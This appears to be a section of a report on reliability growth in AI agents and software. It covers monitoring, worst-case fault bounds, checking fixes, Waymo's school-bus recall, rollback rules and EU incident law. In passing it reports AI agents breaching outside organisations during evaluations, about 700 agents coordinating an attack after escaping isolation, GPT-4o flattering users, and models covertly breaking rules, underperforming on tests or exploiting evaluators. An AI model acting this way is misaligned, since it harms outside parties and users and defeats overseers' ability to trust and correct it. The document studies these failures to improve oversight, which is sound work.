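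Pan and colleagues want a check before any action with outside effects, at a control point that the agent can't disable. They suggest fixed rules for clearly forbidden actions and a second monitor for sequences in which each step looks ordinary but the whole doesn't fit the task. For example, the invented agent might make five refunds to one customer, each below the limit for staff approval. The response should depend on the risk, from extra logging to pausing or isolating the agent. They would judge the monitoring by the dangerous actions it misses, its false alarms, and the time it takes to detect and contain a problem.

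### How widely fault rates differ in the field

Even with complete reporting, the time needed to find the remaining faults depends on how rare they are. The classic evidence is *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), in which Edward Adams of IBM analysed design errors that customers reported in the company's software between 1975 and 1980.

The data include how much customers used the software. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, attributes this to IBM's practice of charging by machine usage. He calls the data set tiny but says it is one of the few public ones with usage data.

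Adams found that fault rates differed by orders of magnitude. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of execution. IBM could learn of such faults because many customers ran the same program. On 10,000 machines running continuously, a fault this rare would cause about two failures a year.

*Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) describes the same result as a third of the reports rather than a third of the faults, and concludes that statistical testing can find the faults behind at most two thirds of failures. That conclusion follows only if the very rare faults cause a third of all failures. If they are instead a third of the faults, they cause only a tiny share of failures, because the other faults cause failures so much more often. Adams's own conclusion fits this second reading better. He found that most of the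 benefit of installing fixes in advance came from removing a small number of high-rate faults, which customers found early in the software's life.

He also warned that fixes can introduce new errors. For most faults found after the software had been in use for hundreds of months, he thought the typical customer was better off correcting a problem after it occurred than installing every available fix. Customers of a hosted AI system don't have that choice, since the developer changes the system for everyone. Retraining a model to remove a one-in-a-million failure could easily cause more failures than it prevents.

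The spread of fault rates explains why reliability growth slows. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system under test, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. Total running time rose nearly 12-fold over the same period, from 6,380 units to 74,364.

### A worst-case limit on the remaining failures

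A developer doesn't know the rates of the faults it hasn't found, but it can calculate the most they are likely to contribute to the failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield derived such a limit in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996). It depends only on the number of faults at the start and the amount of use since. They assume that the system continues to be used in the same way, that engineers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that correcting one fault doesn't change the rates of the others.

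A fault with a failure rate of λ per task has a chance of e<sup>−λt</sup> of causing no failure in t tasks. Multiplying this chance by the rate gives the fault's expected contribution to the failure intensity afterward:

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$$

The next table gives this contribution for four faults after 10,000 tasks.

| The fault causes a failure once in | Chance that it remains | Expected failures in the next million tasks |
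|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 tasks | 37% | 37 |
| 100,000 tasks | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000,000 tasks | 99% | 1 |

Frequent faults have almost certainly gone, and very rare ones seldom matter. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero puts the worst case at λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(et). Since no fault can contribute more than this, the expected intensity from N faults is at most

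$$\rho(t) \le \frac{N}{et}$$

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the ordinary software around the invented agent starts with 50 faults. After 10,000 tasks, they cause at most 1.84 failures per 1,000 tasks, which is an MTBF of at least 544. Failures of the language model would come on top of that.

The limit depends on the number of faults, and developers have some evidence of how many ordinary code contains. Ladkin reports that he and three colleagues agreed in 2004 that good practice left fewer than one defect per 1,000 lines. At one per 1,000, the 50 faults in the example would correspond to a program of 50,000 lines. He also cites a smart-card project by Praxis with 0.04 defects per 1,000 lines. A program of the same size built to that standard would have two faults, and its minimum MTBF after 10,000 tasks would be about 13,600 tasks.

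If the developer hears of only a share q of failures, a fault survives undetected with probability e<sup>−qλt</sup>, and the limit rises to N/(eqt). If one failure in five is reported, the 50 faults could cause up to 9.2 failures per 1,000 tasks, an MTBF of only 109. To be sure of an MTBF of 250 on these assumptions, the developer would need about 23,000 tasks, compared with 4,600 if every failure were reported. The formula sets no limit for faults that nobody reports, because they keep causing failures at their full rate indefinitely.

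Bishop and Bloomfield reach the same multiplication for faults that are hard to diagnose. If engineers need d failures before they can correct a fault, the limit becomes d times as high. This simplified formula fits the case where each failure has a one-in-d chance of leading to a correction. If engineers always need exactly five failures, the true worst case is about 38 per cent higher than the formula gives, at 12.7 failures per 1,000 tasks in this example.

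Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with several sets of data. In an experiment with three programs that had 31 distinct faults between them, most of the times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum average. The worst exception came from a fault that an earlier correction had introduced. The MTBF of a generation of telephone switches was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum, but it dropped after extensive use, apparently because the company was installing switches at sites that used them differently.

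These comparisons are easier than a real forecast. Bishop and Bloomfield knew the number of faults in the experiment, and for the other systems they assumed the total was 1.5 times the number engineers had already found. A developer has to choose N before the failures arrive. The limit can also be too pessimistic, because it treats every remaining fault as if it had the worst possible rate. If the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit is about four times too high. Bishop and Bloomfield's later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, obtains a less pessimistic limit by assuming that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution.

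Nobody has a credible value of N for the language model itself. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that if a program had infinitely many tiny faults, correcting them one at a time would never improve it. A model that makes small errors on a vast range of phrasings may be closer to that case than to a program with 50 faults. Retraining also resets t to zero.

### When one defect hides the others

A monitor can log many findings and still miss the important failures. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* tested this with an AI system that audits company accounts. The researchers generated documents such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of them, they also made a second set containing one deliberate error, such as a wrong total or an impossible date. The audit system processed all 220 sets.

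The system had two serious defects. It treated every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents never received the related ones. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, but the pattern of findings was the same with and without the 100 deliberate errors, because the effects of the broken connections hid them all.

The experiment's design partly determined the result. The audit system reported no problems in any document, so the monitors had no judgements about errors to use. They instead measured the process, including how long each step took and how completely the system had extracted the data. A person who checked the totals could still have found the wrong ones. All the documents were synthetic, and the study covered one system with two defects.

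The monitoring also sent 243 findings to people for investigation, and 220 of them were false alarms that arose because the test software had counted hidden files as missing documents. The paper acknowledges this and recalculates the saving in human review without them, but its discussion and conclusion still present them as evidence of a gap in the audit system. Four of the five authors work at Reins AI, a company that has published a white paper on the reliability and repair of agents. Independent researchers should repeat the work before anyone relies on its advice to monitor systems early.

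One defect could still hide others. If the hypothetical agent's order lookup returned nothing, the agent might send every request to staff, and the developer would learn nothing about how it reads delivery dates. Wrong refusals could then appear for the first time after engineers repaired the lookup. The developer should therefore start a new growth curve after removing a defect that affected every task. A lookup that failed only for large orders would hide less, because failures on other orders would remain visible.

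### How long it took to discover agent incidents in 2026

Incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long harmful actions by AI agents can go unnoticed. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but this became known only in August. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

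OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security evaluation. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established four days later that its agents had probably carried it out.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became known | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June | August | One to three months |
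| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Public on 30 July | Up to four months for the earliest |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Public on 16 July; traced to OpenAI's agents on 20 July | Three days to become public, seven to trace |

The Anthropic figure is an upper limit, because the company may have discovered the breaches well before it disclosed them. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim identified the problem before the developer did.

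A shortage of data doesn't explain that delay. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. If OpenAI had raised an alarm at the first message between agents, it might have prevented the attack. Pan and colleagues recommend comparing the target and purpose of each action with what the evaluation authorises, instead of looking only for suspicious commands.

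Customers are exposed to a fault for as long as it takes engineers to notice it and then fix it. Suppose the invented agent handles 100,000 tasks a week and a fault affects one task in 10,000. If nobody notices the fault for two months, customers will experience nearly 90 failures before engineers start fixing it.

The incidents at Anthropic and Hugging Face happened during evaluations, so exposure had begun before release. Pan and colleagues note that evaluators had reduced or disabled ordinary safeguards in such tests, which can make an evaluation more dangerous to outsiders than normal service. A developer should start counting exposure and reporting failures as soon as its system can affect anything outside the test. If testers connect the invented agent to live payments, a wrong payment during testing costs as much as one after launch.

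These incidents don't give a failure rate, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published the exposure. The delays also probably understate how long incidents usually stay hidden, since the ones that have stayed hidden longest are missing from the list.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) will require providers to monitor high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

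These duties don't yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The invented refund agent is probably not high-risk, so its developer would have no such duty even then.

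Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

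The fixed time limits start when the company becomes aware of the incident or of its model's involvement. If the five-day limit had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, it would have started around 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, rather than on 11 July, when the attack began. A company that monitors its systems poorly therefore has to report fewer incidents and can report them later. Article 72 partly corrects this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to look for problems, but it applies to systems on the market, so it wouldn't cover an agent that escapes from an internal evaluation.

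### Uses that the developer cannot see

Business customers may forbid a developer to store or read their data, often for good reasons, since a refund request can contain a home address, bank details or an account of an illness. Pan and colleagues accept that developers may have to protect such content but want them to keep enough of the record to reconstruct a failure. The invented agent's developer could keep the version, type of request, decision and any later correction for every task, and ask permission to read the full text of a small sample. It would then know the agent's failure rate but would often have to ask the customer for help finding the cause of a failure.

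The developer also gets no records from people who run a model with published weights on their own computers. Download counts are a poor substitute for exposure, because one copy may handle a million tasks and another none. Jones describes the same weakness in recent software data, which count downloads, app installations or page views. People who find a fault may fix it or work around it without telling the developer.

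For hosted systems, most of the evidence comes from the companies' own reports. Companies choose what to look for, how to classify it and, outside their legal duties, whether to publish it. Two companies with the same failure rate can therefore publish different numbers of incidents, and the one that searches more thoroughly will seem less safe. Regulators could make the reports easier to compare by requiring companies to state how many tasks their systems ran, what share they checked at random, and how many failures outsiders discovered first.

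## Install the fixes and check that reliability has grown

Installing a fix doesn't guarantee that the failure will stop. The invented agent's growth plan assumes that a fix removes, on average, 80 per cent of the intensity of the failure mode it targets. A developer that never checks this figure may keep widening access to an agent that is hardly improving.

### How fixes fail

Suppose the invented agent refuses a valid refund because it confused the order date with the delivery date. One engineer might blame the wording of the refund policy and rewrite it, which wouldn't stop the refusals. Another might find the cause but add a date check only for clothing, because the customer who complained had bought a coat. A third might correct the date for every product but accidentally make the agent accept returns after the deadline.

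Incorrect fixes are common in ordinary software. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the fixes they sampled were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, 39 per cent of fixes were incorrect. Developers who had never worked on the files concerned made 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes.

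According to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, almost half of the bad fixes were serious. The post also quotes the software consultant Capers Jones, who estimates that about 7 per cent of repairs add a new defect, and more than 20 per cent in very complex and badly structured programs. His estimate is lower than the study's partly because it leaves out fixes that fail without adding a defect.

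Error rates like these could ruin the invented agent's plan. If 14.8 per cent of its fixes achieve nothing and the rest have an effectiveness of 0.8, average effectiveness falls to 0.68, and the agent needs about 89,000 tasks instead of 10,000 to reach an MTBF of 250 tasks. If 24.4 per cent achieve nothing, its growth potential is 219 tasks, so it can't reach 250.

### What happens if the fixes are half effective

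The next table gives the invented agent's MTBF for three values of average fix effectiveness. In the middle row, one fix in five does nothing.

| Average fix effectiveness | MTBF after 2,000 tasks | MTBF after 10,000 tasks | Highest MTBF reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 156 | 250 | 357 |
| 0.64 | 140 | 192 | 236 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 160 | 182 |

With a fix effectiveness of 0.5, the agent reaches an MTBF of 160 after 10,000 tasks and can never exceed 182, so it cannot meet the goal of 250.

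The developer could easily miss this at first. In the first release stage of 3,000 tasks, customers would see about 23 failures instead of the planned 19. The agent would still have a 69 per cent chance of staying within the limit of 25 failures and moving on to the next stage.

Counting the failures that recur after a fix is a better check. Before launch, the developer fixed failure modes that caused 4.5 failures per 1,000 tasks. Those modes should cause about three failures in the first stage if the fixes are 80 per cent effective, and about seven if they are only half effective. Suppose the developer investigates if it sees more than four. It would see four or fewer 86 per cent of the time if the fixes are 80 per cent effective, but only 20 per cent of the time if they are half effective.

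This check needs a reliable way to recognise a recurrence. If reviewers label every recurrence as a new failure mode, all the fixes will seem to have worked.

### How much use it takes to confirm an improvement

To confirm that reliability has grown overall, the developer has to compare failure rates before and after the fixes. Suppose it wants at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting an improvement when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement from M<sub>1</sub> to M<sub>2</sub>. If both versions complete the same number of tasks, each needs approximately

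$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(M_1+M_2)}{\left[\ln(M_2/M_1)\right]^2}$$

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent and 80 per cent chances.

For an improvement from 156 to 250, n is about 11,000 tasks. The old version would fail about 70 times and the new one about 44 times. The developer would therefore need about 22,000 tasks across both versions to confirm an improvement that it planned to achieve in 8,000.

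Smaller increases in MTBF are harder to confirm. The first stage of 3,000 tasks should provide enough fixes to raise the MTBF from 156 to 206, but confirming that increase would take about 29,000 tasks on each version.

Running the new version for longer can't make up for a short record of the old one, because the old version's failure rate would still be poorly measured. A developer that replaced the old version after 3,000 tasks would have only about a two in three chance of confirming even the larger improvement, to 250, however long it ran the new one.

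These figures also assume that failures are independent. One customer may repeat a request that the agent can't handle, or a broken order lookup may cause 20 failures in an hour. If such clusters double the variance of the failure counts, the developer needs twice as many tasks. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian methods that can avoid the assumption of independence.

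The developer can avoid much of this effort by running both versions on the same requests. The old version continues to serve customers while the new one makes its decisions in the background, and staff review only the requests on which the two disagree. If the new version avoids some of the old version's failures and adds none, about 2,800 requests should be enough to detect the improvement to 250. But if the agent's answer to the same request varies from run to run, many disagreements will be due to chance, and in the worst case this method will save no effort.

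Checking a single fix is easier if engineers can reproduce the failure. In the last-afternoon fault, for example, the agent wrongly refuses 20 per cent of valid requests. A fix with an effectiveness of 0.5 would reduce this to 10 per cent, and one with an effectiveness of 0.8 would reduce it to 4 per cent. The developer could run 120 valid requests and accept the fix if no more than six fail. The first fix would pass this test about 4 per cent of the time and the second about 79 per cent of the time. The requests should vary in product and wording so that a fix that covers only the reported case does not pass.

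### Testing for a trend

When fixes arrive too often to compare one version with the next, the developer can test whether failures are becoming rarer over the whole period. Suppose n failures occur during T units of exposure. If the failure intensity is constant, they are equally likely to occur at any point, so their average position should be close to the middle. If reliability is growing, more of them will occur near the beginning. The Laplace test measures the difference:

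$$U = \frac{\bar t - T/2}{T/\sqrt{12n}}$$

Here t̄ is the average exposure at which the failures occurred. A test statistic below −1.645 is evidence of reliability growth at the 5 per cent level.

In NIST's 1,500-hour test with eight failures, the average failure time was 585 hours, so U is −1.08. Chance alone would produce a value that low about 14 per cent of the time. Another standard test, designed for Crow's power-law curve, adds up the logarithms of T divided by each failure time and gives a probability of about 7 per cent. Neither result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although NIST estimated from its fitted curve that the MTBF had risen to 333 hours.

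A clear drop in the failure rate doesn't prove that the fixes caused it, because an easier mix of requests also lowers the rate. A self-driving car company that moves its cars from city streets to quiet suburbs will see the same effect.

To rule this out, the developer can keep some requests on the old version as a control group, so that both versions face the same kinds of customer at the same time. Confirming the improvement from 156 to 250 takes about 23,000 tasks in total if the developer splits requests equally, and about 51,500 if it keeps only 10 per cent on the old version. A larger control group gives a result sooner but exposes more customers to known faults. The developer shouldn't use a control group at all for a fault that could do grave harm.

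### What disengagements in California can measure

The Californian self-driving data are one of the few public records that can show a trend in an AI system's failures per unit of use. Pan and colleagues grouped the 479 disengagements by company and month, then fitted a model in which the expected count is proportional to the miles driven and the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month. The confidence intervals below are calculated from their published estimates and include their correction for extra variation.

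| Company | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's and Zoox's rates showed no clear trend, but they may still have changed. Over the two years, Waymo's rate could have fallen by up to 70 per cent or risen by up to 27 per cent. Zoox's result is weak because its cars had driven only about 98,000 miles.

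The model doesn't show what caused the improvement at Cruise and Pony AI. Pan and colleagues mention that changes in the fleet or its routes could explain some of the variation. They also pooled the data from all of a company's cars, whereas Min and colleagues (2022) had modelled each vehicle separately and found reliability growth for some manufacturers. Software problems were the most common cause of disengagements in one analysis of Californian data that Hong and colleagues cite, so software fixes could plausibly have helped. But the monthly totals don't show whether any particular fix lowered the rate.

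Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger because they depend on the driver. If a company tells its test drivers to take over sooner, its disengagement rate rises, even though testing may become safer. The rate can also fall without any improvement in the software, because drivers come to trust the car and intervene less. A takeover at a confusing junction also counts the same as one that prevents a fatal crash. Pan and colleagues warn against adding collisions to the disengagement total, since they are much rarer and more severe. A company should therefore track collisions separately, along with near misses it finds in recordings.

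### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's driverless cars give a more recent example of a fix that did not end the failures it targeted. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, traces this behaviour to a software release dated 20 August 2025.

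The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed another part of the software, which predicted what other road users would do. That change made the feature hazardous, because the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove past to clear the road.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and later identified an event on 22 September as the first known case of the fault. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so it covered roughly 16 million miles between the first known case and the day the last cars were fixed.

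The violations continued. On 20 November, lawyers for Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter assuring the district that software updates were in place. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update. But the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One occurred on 12 January, well after every car had the fix.

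NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the January incident. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

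The November fix could have worked perfectly and still not prevented the January incident, because a person's wrong answer caused it. Engineers who group failures by cause would assign the incident to a new failure mode, but the danger to a child crossing the road is the same. A developer should therefore count both how often each cause recurs and how often the harmful event happens in total.

The Austin figures also show that the apparent effect of a fix depends heavily on how exposure is measured. The district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November and five more in roughly the next eight weeks. If the old rate had continued for all eight weeks, the chance of five or fewer violations would be only 2 per cent, so the fix seems to have helped. But if schools were closed for about three of those weeks, for Thanksgiving and Christmas, the chance rises to 24 per cent and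 the evidence of improvement is weak. The right measure of exposure is the number of times a Waymo car meets a stopped school bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after the fix was complete. The fix may still have helped, because the period after it was nearly a year, while the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before it. NHTSA also wants to identify what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

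Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

Waymo could have limited the danger while it checked the fix by keeping its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., as Austin's school district asked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused in December to suspend service around schools because it believed the fix was sufficient. Waymo also believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers.

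The district had the better argument, because a mistake could kill a child and the fix had been fully installed for less than three weeks. Waymo acted more cautiously in two recalls in 2026. According to NHTSA, after finding that its cars might drive into standing water, Waymo restricted operations in bad weather and updated its maps while it developed a permanent fix. It also restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fault that could send cars into closed construction zones, according to a later recall notice (NHTSA, 2026).

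### Checking a fix to an AI model

A developer can respond to a fault in an AI system by changing the model, its instructions or the software around it. These fixes tend to fail in different ways, so each needs its own checks.

| Fix | How it may fail | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Changes behaviour unrelated to the fault | All earlier tests, plus new requests of every kind |
| New instructions | Work only for some phrasings, or conflict with other instructions | Many phrasings, including requests that the change shouldn't affect |
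| A filter on requests or answers | Misses reworded cases or blocks legitimate ones | The share of bad cases missed and good cases blocked |
| Narrower permissions | Leave another route to the same action, or stop useful work | Every tool that could perform the forbidden action |

Narrower permissions are usually the easiest to verify, because engineers can inspect the code that enforces them. Retraining is the hardest.

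On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that combined several changes, including more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have weakened the training that had limited flattery.

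Before release, the update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. A trial that measures whether users like an answer is unlikely to reveal this fault, because people often enjoy flattery.

OpenAI first changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It was able to complete the rollback in about a day because it still had a working earlier version and controlled every copy in use.

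Researchers have also produced such side effects deliberately. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The experiment shows that narrow retraining can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. It doesn't measure how often safety training has such effects, because the researchers weren't trying to repair anything.

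Retraining can also improve a model's behaviour on tasks unlike those used in training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on tests. Across 26 sets of tasks unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, which corresponds to a fix effectiveness of about 0.97.

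That figure may be too high for ordinary use. The models' written reasoning often indicated that they recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert actions. They couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. A developer can reduce this problem by testing fixes on requests from real use, with the new version running in the background so that its decisions have no effect.

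Pan and colleagues also warn that when a system modifies itself, an update may raise its test score because the system has learned to exploit the evaluator, and the update may damage abilities the system already had. The developer of the invented agent should withhold some test requests from the engineers and the training data, and use them only to check finished fixes.

The timing of a check can also matter. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Faddi and colleagues (2025) in which an image classifier was retrained while under attack. Its accuracy could fall and then recover as training continued, so a single measurement might have been unusually high or low.

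### How much old evidence applies to a new version

Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but the release that introduced the school-bus fault came out the following month. A long record with one version therefore did not guarantee that the next version would have no new faults.

Discarding the whole record after every update would also be wasteful, because most of the software usually stays the same. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how far an old system's failure history can support confidence in a replacement that people believe to be better. Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian methods, which make pessimistic assumptions where the assessor lacks knowledge. They found that this approach also exposes possible fallacies in informal arguments that a replacement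 is at least as good as the old system.

A simplified, invented example shows how such an argument can go wrong. Suppose that either version of the invented agent may contain a fault that sends money to the wrong person. Before seeing any evidence from use, the developer assigns these probabilities:

| | New version has no fault | New version has the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version has no fault** | 50% | 10% |
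| **Old version has the fault** | 20% | 20% |

The new version is worse than the old one only in the top right cell, so the developer is 90 per cent confident that the update makes things no worse. The developer then observes the old version for long enough to rule out the fault there, and might conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the new version is also free of it.

The correct figure is 50 divided by 60, or 83 per cent. Ruling out a fault in the old version removes the bottom row, which leaves the 50 per cent chance that both versions are sound and the 10 per cent chance that only the old one is. The old version's record has still raised the developer's confidence in the new version from 70 to 83 per cent. But it has also ruled out the cases in which the update could have been an improvement, and further safe use of the old version can't raise that confidence further.

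The developer therefore needs evidence about the update itself, such as a review of the changed code or a record of safe use of the new version. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives methods for combining claims of improvement with statistical evidence. These methods can't provide the initial probabilities, which are particularly hard to justify after retraining because nobody knows exactly what has changed.

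After a small change, the developer of the invented agent can keep part of the old record. If it edits the instructions for damaged goods, the record for those requests no longer applies, but the payment software's record still applies in full because its code hasn't changed. The developer should check a sample of other requests before relying on the rest of the old record.

### When to close a failure report and when to roll back

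A refund or an installed fix isn't enough reason to close a failure report. Suppose the last-afternoon refusals occurred three times in 2,000 test tasks. If the fix did nothing and customers sent similar requests, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no refusals of this kind in the next 2,000 tasks. Two thousand clean tasks are therefore reasonable evidence that the fix had some effect, provided that staff check every decision. If the developer relies on customers who report only one failure in five, it needs 10,000 tasks without a reported failure.

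Showing in this way that the fix is at least 80 per cent effective would take 10,000 fully checked tasks without a recurrence. A fix that was exactly 80 per cent effective would probably not pass, because it would be expected to allow three failures in that many tasks. The 120 repeated requests are a faster way to measure effectiveness, and ordinary use can then show whether the test requests were realistic.

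For each fix to the invented agent, the developer could use the following rules:

1. Before installation, repeat the original failure with varied requests, then rerun the tests for all earlier fixes and compare the old and new versions on recent requests.
2. Install the fix for a small share of requests first, and keep any containment in place until the failure rate has fallen without its help.
3. Reopen the report if the same harmful event happens again, even if the cause is different.
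4. Roll back immediately if the new version causes a grave failure or disables a safeguard.
5. Set a limit on ordinary failures before installation, and roll back when the new version reaches it.

For the second release stage of 5,000 tasks, a limit of 36 ordinary failures would distinguish successful updates from harmful ones fairly well. If the fixes raise the MTBF to 206 as planned, the agent will reach the limit less than 2 per cent of the time. If they lower it to 100, the agent will reach the limit 98 per cent of the time. If they have no effect and the MTBF stays at 156, the agent will reach the limit only about a quarter of the time, so the developer still needs to count recurrences to identify useless updates.

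Even a harmful update may take 3,600 tasks to produce 36 failures. At 100,000 tasks a week, that is about six hours. At 1,000 tasks a week, it is nearly a month, so the developer should also set lower limits for the first few hundred tasks and allow for the extra false alarms.

A rollback requires a working copy of the old version, including its instructions, tools and permissions, and somebody with the authority to restore it without waiting for a meeting. The old version must also be safe enough to use. If the update fixed a flaw that let strangers collect other people's refunds, rolling back would restore the flaw, and the developer should have staff handle refunds again instead.

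Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one did. The developer of the invented agent should use its task log to find every refund request the faulty version decided, have staff review those decisions, and pay the customers it wrongly refused.
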